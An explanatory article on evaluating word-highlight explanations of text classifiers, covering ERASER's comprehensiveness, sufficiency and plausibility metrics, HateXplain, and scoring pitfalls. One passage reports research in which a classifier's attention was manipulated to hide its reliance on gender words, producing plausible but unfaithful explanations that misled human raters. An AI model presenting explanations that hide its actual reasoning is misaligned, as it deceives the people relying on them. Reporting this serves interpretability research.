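# Faithfulness and plausibility metrics for explanations of text classifiers

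## Highlighted words as explanations of a text classifier

A text classifier assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why the classifier made a particular decision. Researchers therefore often explain a single decision by highlighting the words that supposedly produced it. These highlights are easy to make and view, but they can be wrong. To test them, faithfulness metrics measure how the classifier's confidence changes when words are removed, while plausibility metrics compare the highlighted words with those that people marked as evidence.

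### From a prediction to a highlight

Suppose a classifier is given an invented ten-word review: "A dull script, but the acting is wonderful and funny." It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token, ignoring punctuation. The classifier then outputs a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to 1. If it gives 0.90 to "positive" and 0.10 to "negative", the predicted label is "positive".

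An attribution score is a number given to each token that says how much it contributed to the prediction. A score above zero means that the token pushed towards the predicted class, and a score below zero means that it pushed away. For this review the scores might look like this:

| A | dull | script | but | the | acting | is | wonderful | and | funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

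A rationale is a set of tokens offered as the reason for the prediction. It is usually built from the scores by keeping the k highest-scoring tokens. With k = 2, the rationale is "wonderful" and "funny". With k = 3, ranking by signed score adds "acting", while ranking by absolute value adds "dull", whose negative score means it counted against the prediction. An evaluator has to settle both k and the ranking rule before the results of any metric can be meaningfully interpreted.

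Several kinds of method can produce the scores. Many neural text models contain an attention layer, which combines the tokens' internal vectors into a weighted sum, and the weights can serve directly as scores. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that these vectors usually already carry information from neighbouring words, so a large weight at the position of "wonderful" may reflect those neighbours rather than the word itself.

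Gradient methods ask how fast the output would change if a token's input vector changed slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example of what can go wrong. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for a change that it alone caused. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, often a vector of zeros) to the actual input x:

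IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores then sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the classifier's output on the input and on the baseline. The scores in the table sum to 0.40, which would be correct if the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.50 on the baseline.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes random subsets of words, records the classifier's output on each shortened text, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the texts closest to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores each word by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the change in the output when the word is added to the text, averaged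 over every order in which the words could be added. A ten-word text has 1,024 subsets of words, and each further word doubles that number, so practical versions estimate the average.

These methods can give different, defensible answers even when each is working correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley calculation gives each variable one half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that such disagreement is the general case, because every method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the input with. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank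 correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

All of these methods explain a classifier that uses the whole text. A select-then-predict model instead classifies the text using only the highlighted words. In Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), one network (the selector) picks the words, and another (the predictor) outputs a label based on them. They trained the two networks together, without any human highlights, to minimise the prediction error plus penalties on the number of selected words and the gaps between them. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the model should select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

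Some researchers treat these rationales as faithful by construction because the predictor sees only the selected words. This guarantee is limited, because the selector still sees the whole text and can signal the label through its choice of words. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. For example, a selector could pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then classify every text correctly by detecting which position the word came from, even though the word itself explains nothing. A similar failure occurred in their experiments on beer reviews, where one select-then-predict model's rationale for a negative label was a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no".

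### Faithfulness and plausibility

We can describe the problem with that beer review by separating two qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. For highlights, researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with the tokens that annotators marked. This measure is somewhat narrower than the definition, since a reader may find a highlight convincing even if no annotator would have produced it.

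Jacovi and Goldberg's central claim is that human agreement with an explanation is not evidence of its faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations in advance to test against. Annotators can only explain why they think a text deserves its label, and a model may reach the same label for different reasons. Using correct labels in the evaluation introduces the same bias because it measures what the model should have done, whereas an explanation method should work as well on a model's mistakes as on its successes.

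They extend the argument to tests of whether explanations help people do a task better. A system could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would accurately explain the classifier's behavior.

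The first step of the argument overlooks partial knowledge. A person can know one fact about a model, such as that it depends on a certain word, without understanding the rest, and that fact may be enough to refute a particular explanation. But people learn such facts by running experiments on the model, not by judging whether a highlight looks sensible, so the conclusion about human agreement still holds.

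Pruthi and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, after removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender would be a useful clue. One network's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.3% when they blanked out the gender words, so it was using those words. They then retrained it with a penalty on attention to words such as "she" and "Mr.". The share of attention on gender words fell from about 50% to under 0.1%, with no loss of accuracy.

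Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted predictions from each version. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention weights and none with the manipulated weights. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. The panel was tiny, but its members agreed almost perfectly. A test on a related task, predicting the gender of a biography's subject, suggests how the manipulation works. When Pruthi and colleagues set all attention on the pronouns to zero after training, the same type of network still got over 99% of cases right, because the information had already moved into the vectors of neighbouring words.

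Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the reverse case, an explanation that is faithful but implausible. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's highlights for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" mattered to the classifier because it occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An annotator would not mark "Posting" as evidence of atheism, so this highlight would do badly on any measure of agreement with people. It is still very useful, because it reveals that the classifier relies on a word unrelated to either subject.

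Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of methods for evaluating explanations, that a strange explanation, such as an odd highlight, may come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and that people cannot reliably tell which. Some errors also do more harm than others. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An implausible explanation will at least make the judge suspicious. A plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

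An explanation does not have to be perfectly faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, and to ask whether it is high enough for the intended use. Common faithfulness metrics suit this approach because they produce scores on a scale, but they do not determine what score is high enough.

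### Where the metrics came from

Testing a rationale by deleting it began as a way of training classifiers. For *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight the passages in 1,800 film reviews that indicated whether someone should see the film. They made contrast examples from each review by deleting one highlighted passage at a time, and required the classifier to be less confident of the label on a contrast example than on the original. For example, the classifier should be less confident that the ten-word review is positive when "wonderful" and "funny" are deleted.

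Yu and colleagues turned this intuition into conditions on the rationale. Sufficiency requires that the selected words predict the label as well as the full text does. Comprehensiveness requires that the remaining words predict it worse than the selected words do, by some margin. Compactness requires that the rationale contain few words in few separate pieces. Comprehensiveness rules out degeneration because, if the selector's choice of words only encodes the label, the real evidence is left among the remaining words. To enforce comprehensiveness, they trained a third network to predict the label from the remaining words and rewarded the selector when that network predicted poorly.

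*ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning; DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined these pieces into a benchmark, a shared collection of datasets and metrics for comparing methods. It kept the terms "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" but redefined them. Yu and colleagues had asked whether the true label could be predicted from the remaining words. ERASER measures how far an existing classifier's probability for its own predicted class falls when the rationale is removed, or when only the rationale is kept. This needs no retraining, which is a large practical advantage, but the result depends on how that classifier responds to texts with missing words.

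DeYoung and colleagues added three measures of agreement with human highlights to these two scores: an F1 score over tokens, an F1 score over partly matching spans, and the area under a precision-recall curve for methods that rank tokens. They did not claim that these were the best possible metrics, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. Even so, *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the set as the common protocol for explainable hate speech detection. There are many alternatives. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on evaluation metrics for explanations and sorted their contributions into 41 groups.

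### The datasets

ERASER contains seven datasets, all with human rationales. Most already existed, and DeYoung and colleagues converted them to one format and added annotations where the originals were incomplete.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide from a clinical trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
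| Movie Reviews | Label a film review positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | Judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

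Movie Reviews is the only one of the datasets whose task is to classify a single free-standing text. It derives from the reviews annotated by Zaidan and colleagues, who told annotators that they need not mark everything. A method would lose points for finding real evidence that the annotator skipped, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for the Movie Reviews test set and for part of the test data in Evidence Inference and BoolQ. Most of the datasets have whole sentences marked, while Movie Reviews has shorter spans, so a score on one dataset is a poor guide to the score on another.

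Much of the work on training classifiers with human rationales uses a different dataset, HateXplain. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected its 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab and paid crowd workers to label them. Three annotators classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority choice became its label. This gave 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. The three annotators all chose different classes for the remaining 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis.

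For each hateful or offensive post, two or three annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4. Normal posts have no highlights, so agreement with the annotators can be measured only on hateful and offensive posts.

The annotators often disagreed. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Mathew and colleagues report 0.46 for the labels, and Muscato and colleagues report 0.49 for the highlights. Some of the labels may also be wrong. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier whose output differed from the official label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and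 judged the label doubtful in 335 of them, or 17% of the whole test set. This figure leaves out any bad labels that the classifier reproduced, because the researchers reviewed only posts on which the classifier and the label disagreed. It also depends on the judgment of only two people, on a task where three annotators regularly disagree.

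## Scoring a rationale against human highlights

A plausibility score is simple to calculate, but the evaluator must first combine several people's highlights into one reference and convert a list of attribution scores into one rationale. Most of the choices that affect the score occur in these two steps.

### Preparing the human reference

An evaluator needs to know whether the annotators marked all the evidence for a label or only enough to justify it. The difference can be large. DeYoung and colleagues report that the original highlights in the validation set of Movie Reviews covered 7.45% of the tokens. In 50 reviews where annotators marked all the evidence, the highlights covered 19.10%.

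Suppose a method found exactly the exhaustive highlights, and the evaluator scored it against the original ones. If the same proportions held, and the original marks all lay inside the exhaustive ones, the method's recall (the share of human-marked tokens that it found) would be perfect, but its precision (the share of the tokens it selected that the annotators had marked) would be only 0.39. A recall of 0.8 means that the method found 80% of the marked tokens, which is 80% of the evidence only if the annotators marked everything.

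Researchers sometimes disagree about which datasets have exhaustive highlights. DeYoung and colleagues list FEVER as more or less exhaustive by default, while Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, do not expect its highlights to cover all the relevant text. Telling annotators to be exhaustive helps but does not guarantee that they will be. Carton and colleagues show a Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, only one of which the annotators marked, although they had been told to mark every attack.

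Some texts contain several pieces of evidence, each sufficient on its own. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, give the example of a FEVER claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence of the document states that she married four times, and the next describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended. Either sentence is enough to verify the claim. If the evaluator pools both into one reference, a method that returns only one of them recovers only about half of the reference. Glockner and colleagues therefore score each rationale against the human rationale it most resembles. They also count sentences rather than tokens, so that long sentences do not dominate the score.

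These decisions can change a score more than switching methods would. DeYoung and colleagues tested a pipeline in which one network picks out sentences and a second network classifies the text from them. Both networks are versions of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model. They report a token F1 of 0.145 on Movie Reviews. Glockner and colleagues report a sentence-level F1 of 0.717 for the same pipeline on the same dataset, where the average review has almost nine separate human rationales. On MultiRC, where each question has only one rationale, the token and sentence-level scores are nearly identical, at 0.412 and 0.416.

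When several people have highlighted the same text, the evaluator has to combine their marks. Muscato and colleagues print the highlights of three annotators for a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of immigration. Between them the annotators marked nine words:

| Words | Annotators who marked them | In the majority reference | In the union reference | Graded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 | yes | yes | 1.00 |
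| illegal, liberal | 2 | yes | yes | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 | no | yes | 0.33 |

Of the classifiers that Muscato and colleagues trained, one highlighted exactly the six majority words and another the nine union words. Against the majority reference, the six-word rationale has a token F1 of 1.00 and the nine-word rationale 0.80, and the scores swap against the union reference. Which of the two classifiers scores higher on this post therefore depends only on the choice of reference.

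The union also includes evidence for a label other than the post's official one. Only one annotator marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", and that annotator had labelled the post offensive, while the other two called it hate speech. An evaluator who wants a union could reasonably build it only from the highlights of annotators who chose the majority label.

A majority rule can become a union, keeping every token that anyone marked, when only two annotators supplied highlights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who supplied highlights marked it. A token therefore needs two votes if there are three such annotators, but only one if there are two. HateXplain has posts of both kinds, so the rule is stricter for some posts than for others. Requiring more than half would create the opposite imbalance,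 because a token would then need both votes on the posts with two such annotators.

Graded values keep the disagreement that the other two references discard, and some researchers use them as a training target. They are harder to use for scoring because token F1, IOU-F1 and the usual form of AUPRC need a yes-or-no reference. Muscato and colleagues describe a version of AUPRC that treats the graded values as degrees of relevance, but they give no formula for it.

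Some classes have no human highlights, such as the normal posts in HateXplain. Recall is then zero divided by zero, and any token a method highlights is a mistake. The toolkit ferret, which compares explanation methods, returns a token F1 of 0 for such posts unless the method highlights nothing. Normal posts make up 41% of the HateXplain posts that have a majority label. If an evaluator included them as empty references, a method with an average token F1 of 0.60 on hateful and offensive posts would drop to about 0.36 overall.

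Evaluators usually leave out texts that have no highlights. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) removes the neutral class from a dataset of tweets for this reason, but also tries a version with every class. The EvalxNLP toolkit skips the plausibility metrics when the user supplies no human rationale, according to its *Benchmarking* guide. A list of zeros is different from a missing rationale, so an evaluator should check which of the two the data contain.

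Less extreme differences between classes matter too. Carton and colleagues found that human highlights cover under 5% of the average Wikipedia comment without an attack and 35% of the average comment with one. In e-SNLI, they cover close to 40% of the text when one sentence follows from the other, but 16% when the two are neutral. A random highlight matches human highlights more often in classes where people mark more text, so it makes sense to report scores by class.

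The last step is to line up the human marks with the classifier's tokens. Annotators mark words or stretches of characters, while a classifier may split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* uses character positions to find the tokens inside each marked span. "Unwatchable" then counts as three tokens, so words that the classifier splits have more influence on the score. The alternative is to add up the pieces' attribution scores and compare whole words. This is the safer choice for comparing two classifiers that split text differently, because comparing tokens would give each classifier its own reference.

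Long texts are also harder to score because many classifiers accept only a limited number of tokens. BERT's limit is 512, about two-thirds of the average film review in ERASER. If the evaluator truncates the human highlights at the same point as the input, the score ignores any evidence in the last third of a typical review. Otherwise, the explanation method loses recall for failing to highlight words that the classifier never received.

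### Choosing how many tokens to keep

When a rationale consists of the k highest-scoring tokens, k limits the token F1 that the method can reach. If annotators marked h tokens in a text, the best possible token F1 is

2 × min(h, k) / (h + k)

With k = 5, a perfect ranking scores 1.00 on a text with five marked tokens, 0.33 on a text with one, and 0.59 on a text with twelve.

EvalxNLP sets k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset and keeps only tokens that pushed towards the predicted class. DeYoung and colleagues use the same average when they turn scores into rationales for their faithfulness metrics. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) instead keeps a fixed percentage of each text, which adjusts for its length but not for how much evidence it contains. An evaluator could also give each text its own k, equal to the number of tokens people marked in it. This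 removes the ceiling and makes precision and recall equal, but it also gives the method part of the answer, since in normal use nobody would know how many tokens to highlight.

Select-then-predict models are awkward to compare with other models because they set their own number of selected tokens. DeYoung and colleagues note that one such model may have classified text better than their sentence-selecting pipeline partly because it could select any subset of the text, while the pipeline could select only whole sentences. Reporting the average number of selected tokens next to the scores would at least show readers how much text each model selected.

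The length of the human highlights also affects the score. The marked passages in FEVER's validation data average 28 tokens. A method that highlights only the five decisive words in a passage of that length has perfect precision, but its token F1 is 0.30. The score is low mostly because the annotators marked whole sentences.

### Computing the three scores

The invented negative review "The plot was utterly without charm and quite dull throughout" has ten tokens, not counting punctuation. In this example, annotators marked two spans, "utterly without charm" (tokens 4 to 6) and "dull" (token 9). Predicted rationale A is "without charm and" (tokens 5 to 7). Predicted rationale B is "utterly", "charm" and "dull" (tokens 4, 6 and 9).

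**Token F1** ignores spans and compares the two sets of tokens. Writing M for the method's tokens and H for the human ones,

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

Prediction A contains two of the four marked tokens and one unmarked token. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/2 and its token F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. Prediction B contains three marked tokens and no unmarked tokens, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/4 and its token F1 is 6/7, or 0.86.

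A trivial rationale that highlights all ten tokens has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of 0.57, the same as Prediction A. A token F1 above 0.5 may therefore mean very little when a text is short and people marked a large share of its words.

A dataset's F1 score can be computed in two ways. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the texts' F1 scores, and micro-averaging pools the tokens from all texts before computing one F1. Suppose one text has a single marked token, and the method highlights only that token. Another has 20 marked tokens, and the method highlights 20 tokens and gets five right. The macro average is 0.63 and the micro average is 0.29. ferret offers both and uses the macro average by default. Readers can sometimes infer the choice from published numbers. DeYoung and colleagues report an average precision of 0.647, recall of 0.726 and F1 of 0.617 for the human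 annotators of BoolQ. An F1 computed from the average precision and recall would lie between them, so 0.617 must be an average of the texts' F1 scores.

**IOU-F1** compares spans. Where a method ranks single tokens, the evaluator joins neighbouring selected tokens into spans. For a predicted span p and a human span h, the intersection-over-union is

IOU(p, h) = |p ∩ h| / |p ∪ h|

A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with any human span passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted spans that match, recall is the share of human spans that have a match, and IOU-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

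Prediction A is a single span that shares two tokens with "utterly without charm". Together the two spans cover four tokens, so their IOU is exactly 0.5. If a match requires an IOU of at least 0.5, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and IOU-F1 is 0.67. If it requires more than 0.5, nothing matches and IOU-F1 is 0.

Prediction B consists of three one-token spans. "Dull" matches a human span exactly, but "utterly" and "charm" each have an IOU of only 1/3 with the three-token human span. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and IOU-F1 is 0.40 under either rule. Prediction B therefore scores much higher on token F1 but, if an IOU of exactly half counts as a match, much lower on IOU-F1.

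The text of *ERASER* requires an IOU of "more than" one half for a match. Short spans have only a few possible IOU values, so ties at exactly one half are common and the wording can affect results. The stricter rule prevents double matches, because two spans that do not overlap cannot each have an IOU above one half with the same third span. With "at least", a predicted span covering two adjacent marked sentences of equal length would match both. *A sharper definition of alignment for Panoptic Quality* describes the stricter rule's use in the similar problem of matching segments, where each predicted segment should pair with at most one true segment and vice versa.

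The reversal between the two predictions also occurs in practice. DeYoung and colleagues trained the select-then-predict model of Lei and colleagues on Movie Reviews, once with human highlights and once without. The version trained without them had the higher token F1 (0.322 against 0.285). But its IOU-F1 was only 0.012, against 0.124, probably because it picked scattered words, much as in Prediction B.

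Neither token F1 nor IOU-F1 is simply better. A rationale of scattered words can be hard to read or misleading. Prediction B includes "charm" but omits "without", which reverses the meaning of the phrase, yet token F1 counts this as one missing token out of four. IOU-F1, however, gives no credit for a span that falls just short of the threshold.

**AUPRC** avoids the choice of k by scoring the whole ranking. The evaluator moves a cut-off down the list of tokens, from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and computes precision and recall at each step. The area under the resulting curve is approximately

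AUPRC ≈ Σ (recallₙ − recallₙ₋₁) × precisionₙ

where n is the number of tokens above the cut-off. Suppose the method behind Prediction B ranks the tokens "dull", "utterly", "charm", "was", "plot", "without", and then the rest. It finds the four marked tokens at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6, where precision is 1, 1, 1 and 4/6. Each adds one quarter to recall, so the area is 0.92. ferret joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.91 here.

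Another setting controls how ferret treats negative scores. One option replaces them with zero before computing AUPRC, which ties tokens that counted against the class with tokens that had no effect. Ordering those tokens correctly then doesn't raise a method's AUPRC.

A chance level matters even more for AUPRC than for token F1. Random scores should give an AUPRC close to the share of tokens that people marked, or somewhat higher in short texts. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.014 on Evidence Inference, where people had marked a little over 1% of the tokens. On CoS-E, random scores reached 0.594 although people had marked only about 27% of the tokens, so measuring the chance level is safer than estimating it from that share. LIME's AUPRC of 0.544 on CoS-E was worse than random, though it might look respectable without that comparison.

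### Different calculations under similar names

Several calculations have names close to "IOU-F1", and some of them do not use spans. ferret, for example, computes the IOU of the two complete sets of tokens, with no threshold or F1. Its *Benchmarking* guide accurately labels this "Token Intersection Over Union", but the code cites ERASER's definition, so a reader could easily mistake the result for ERASER's score.

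EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics* uses the name "IOU-F1" for the share of texts whose set-based IOU is at least 0.5. Since an IOU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 2/3, this is the same as the share of texts whose token F1 is at least 2/3. The threshold also works badly with a fixed k. If k = 5, a text with one or two marked tokens, or more than ten, can never count as a match, however good the ranking is.

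The appendix of *Disagreeing Rationales* gives another formula, again for complete sets of tokens, 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), which is algebraically equal to token F1. Yet Muscato and colleagues report different values for the two scores, such as 0.539 and 0.651 for one classifier on HateXplain. Their main text describes IOU-F1 with a threshold, for example 50%, so they probably used a threshold to calculate the reported results.

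The two predictions for the invented review show how far apart these versions are:

| Calculation | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Span IOU-F1, match at 0.5 or more | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Span IOU-F1, match above 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Token-set IOU (ferret) | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Share of texts with token-set IOU of 0.5 or more (EvalxNLP) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), token sets (Muscato and colleagues' appendix) | 0.57 | 0.86 |

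Prediction B can score 0.40 or 1.00 on IOU-F1, depending on the code used. IOU-F1 scores from different publications can therefore be safely compared only if both used the same code. An evaluator with unfamiliar code can run these two predictions through it and see which row the scores match.

The definition of AUPRC has also changed between papers. DeYoung and colleagues define it over the ranking of single tokens, but Ghasemi Madani and Minervini write that they calculate it from partial matches between spans.

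### Human agreement as a ceiling

If two careful people often mark different words, no method can match both. Agreement between annotators therefore roughly indicates how high a plausibility score could reasonably go. DeYoung and colleagues report this agreement for six of their seven datasets, using F1 and Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The correction matters because people leave most tokens unmarked, so even careless annotators would agree on most of them.

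| Dataset | Cohen's kappa | F1 | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 |

Some of these figures are probably too high. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote, which included that annotator's own vote. Movie Reviews had only two annotators. If a token needed both votes to be included in the reference, each annotator had marked every token in it, which would explain the average recall of 0.989. The average precision was 0.693, so if the two annotators marked similar amounts of text, comparing them directly would give an F1 of about 0.69 rather than 0.80. The FEVER figure, the highest in the table, is based on 24 documents.

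Agreement is lower on hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.49 for HateXplain's highlights. Muscato and colleagues report 0.62 for HateBRXplain, a collection of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts annotated. Muscato and colleagues also report an average token-set IOU between annotators of 0.67 for HateBRXplain and 0.35 for what is apparently HateXplain, although a misprint gives both figures the same dataset name.

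An average IOU of 0.35 between annotators corresponds to an average token F1 of at most 0.52. Muscato and colleagues' best classifier on HateXplain reached a token F1 of 0.68, so agreement between individual annotators is not a strict upper limit. The classifier does not necessarily judge evidence better than people do, because its score comes from a reference that combines several annotators and is likely to be less erratic than one person's highlights. A fairer ceiling would come from scoring each annotator's highlights against a reference built from the other annotators.

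The ceiling also depends on how much guidance the annotators had. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in three languages, agreement was between 61% and 80% in the early rounds. It rose after the researchers held more guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the data again. Some of that gain surely came from removing careless errors, but some may have come from annotators learning to apply the same rule. In that case, a high score would show agreement with the guidelines more than with what an ordinary reader would find convincing.

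People still disagree when they are asked to rate finished highlights. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate the plausibility of the highlights in 40 HateXplain posts on a scale from 1 to 5. For one post, which mocks girls for joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

### What the scores leave out

All three scores compare positions in a text and ignore what the words mean. If the annotators of the invented review had marked only "dull", a method that highlighted "without charm" would score 0 on both token F1 and IOU-F1, although a reader would probably accept either as a reason for the negative label. Exhaustive highlights reduce this problem because the annotators would then have marked both.

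The scores also treat every marked token as equally important. For the same review, the rationales "without charm" plus "dull" and "utterly without" plus "dull" both have a token F1 of 0.86 and an IOU-F1 of 1.00, even though the second omits "charm", the quality the plot lacks. AUPRC uses the ranking of the method's token scores but not their sizes, and in its usual form it still represents the human highlights as zeros and ones.

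The formulas' most serious omission is the classifier's behavior. Someone could highlight every word in a post that appears on a fixed list of insults, without running the classifier, and might well get a good token F1 on HateXplain.

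## Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency by removing tokens

A rationale may list likely insults without reflecting which words the classifier relied on. An evaluator can detect this by editing the text and running the classifier again. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of DeYoung and colleagues measure the resulting changes in the classifier's confidence.

### The two formulas

Let x be the full text, r the rationale and x \ r the text without the rationale. Let j be the class that the classifier predicts for the full text, and m(x)_j the probability it gives to that class. Then

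comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its tokens lowers the classifier's confidence, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone preserve most of that confidence.

Take the review "A dull script, but the acting is wonderful and funny", which the classifier calls positive with a probability of 0.90. The rationale is "wonderful" and "funny". Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.35 after the evaluator deletes those two words, and 0.80 when only those two words remain. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. (Replacing the words with something else instead of deleting them could change both scores.)

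The class j has to stay the same in all three runs. Without the rationale, the classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.65. A script that takes the highest probability in each run would compute 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, which is less than half of the actual effect.

Using the correct label instead of the predicted one causes a different error. The two labels are the same when the classifier is right, but when it is wrong, comprehensiveness can change sign. If the correct label of this review were "negative", deleting the rationale would raise that label's probability from 0.10 to 0.65. Comprehensiveness would be −0.55, even though "wonderful" and "funny" caused the mistaken prediction.

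Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the classifier more confident in its predicted class. Suppose an explanation method had highlighted only "dull". Deleting that word might raise the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.96, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.06, which correctly indicates that "dull" counted against the prediction.

Sufficiency is negative when the classifier is more confident given the rationale alone than given the full text. For example, its confidence might rise to 0.97 when it sees "wonderful" and "funny" without "dull", for a sufficiency of −0.07. Lower is better, so this counts as an excellent score. But this rationale may not describe the classifier's decision better than one with a sufficiency of 0, because it leaves out the word that made the classifier less sure.

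Negative values can also cancel positive ones when scores are averaged. A method with a sufficiency of 0.20 on half the texts and −0.20 on the other half averages 0, the same as a method whose rationales reproduce every probability exactly. Reporting the spread of the scores as well as their average would reveal the difference.

### The same measurement on two sets of tokens

Both metrics measure how far the probability falls when the classifier reads only some of the tokens. For sufficiency those tokens are the rationale, and for comprehensiveness they are the rest of the text. The comprehensiveness of a rationale is therefore the sufficiency of its complement:

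comprehensiveness(r) = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j = sufficiency(x \ r)

In the example, the two scores swap for the eight words outside the rationale, which have a sufficiency of 0.55 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10. Neither score determines the other, because the classifier's output on the two rationale words does not determine its output on the other eight.

Evaluators can use the identity to run a quick test of their code. They pass the complement of a rationale to the sufficiency function and check that it returns the rationale's comprehensiveness. If the numbers differ, the code probably handles removed tokens differently when it computes the two metrics.

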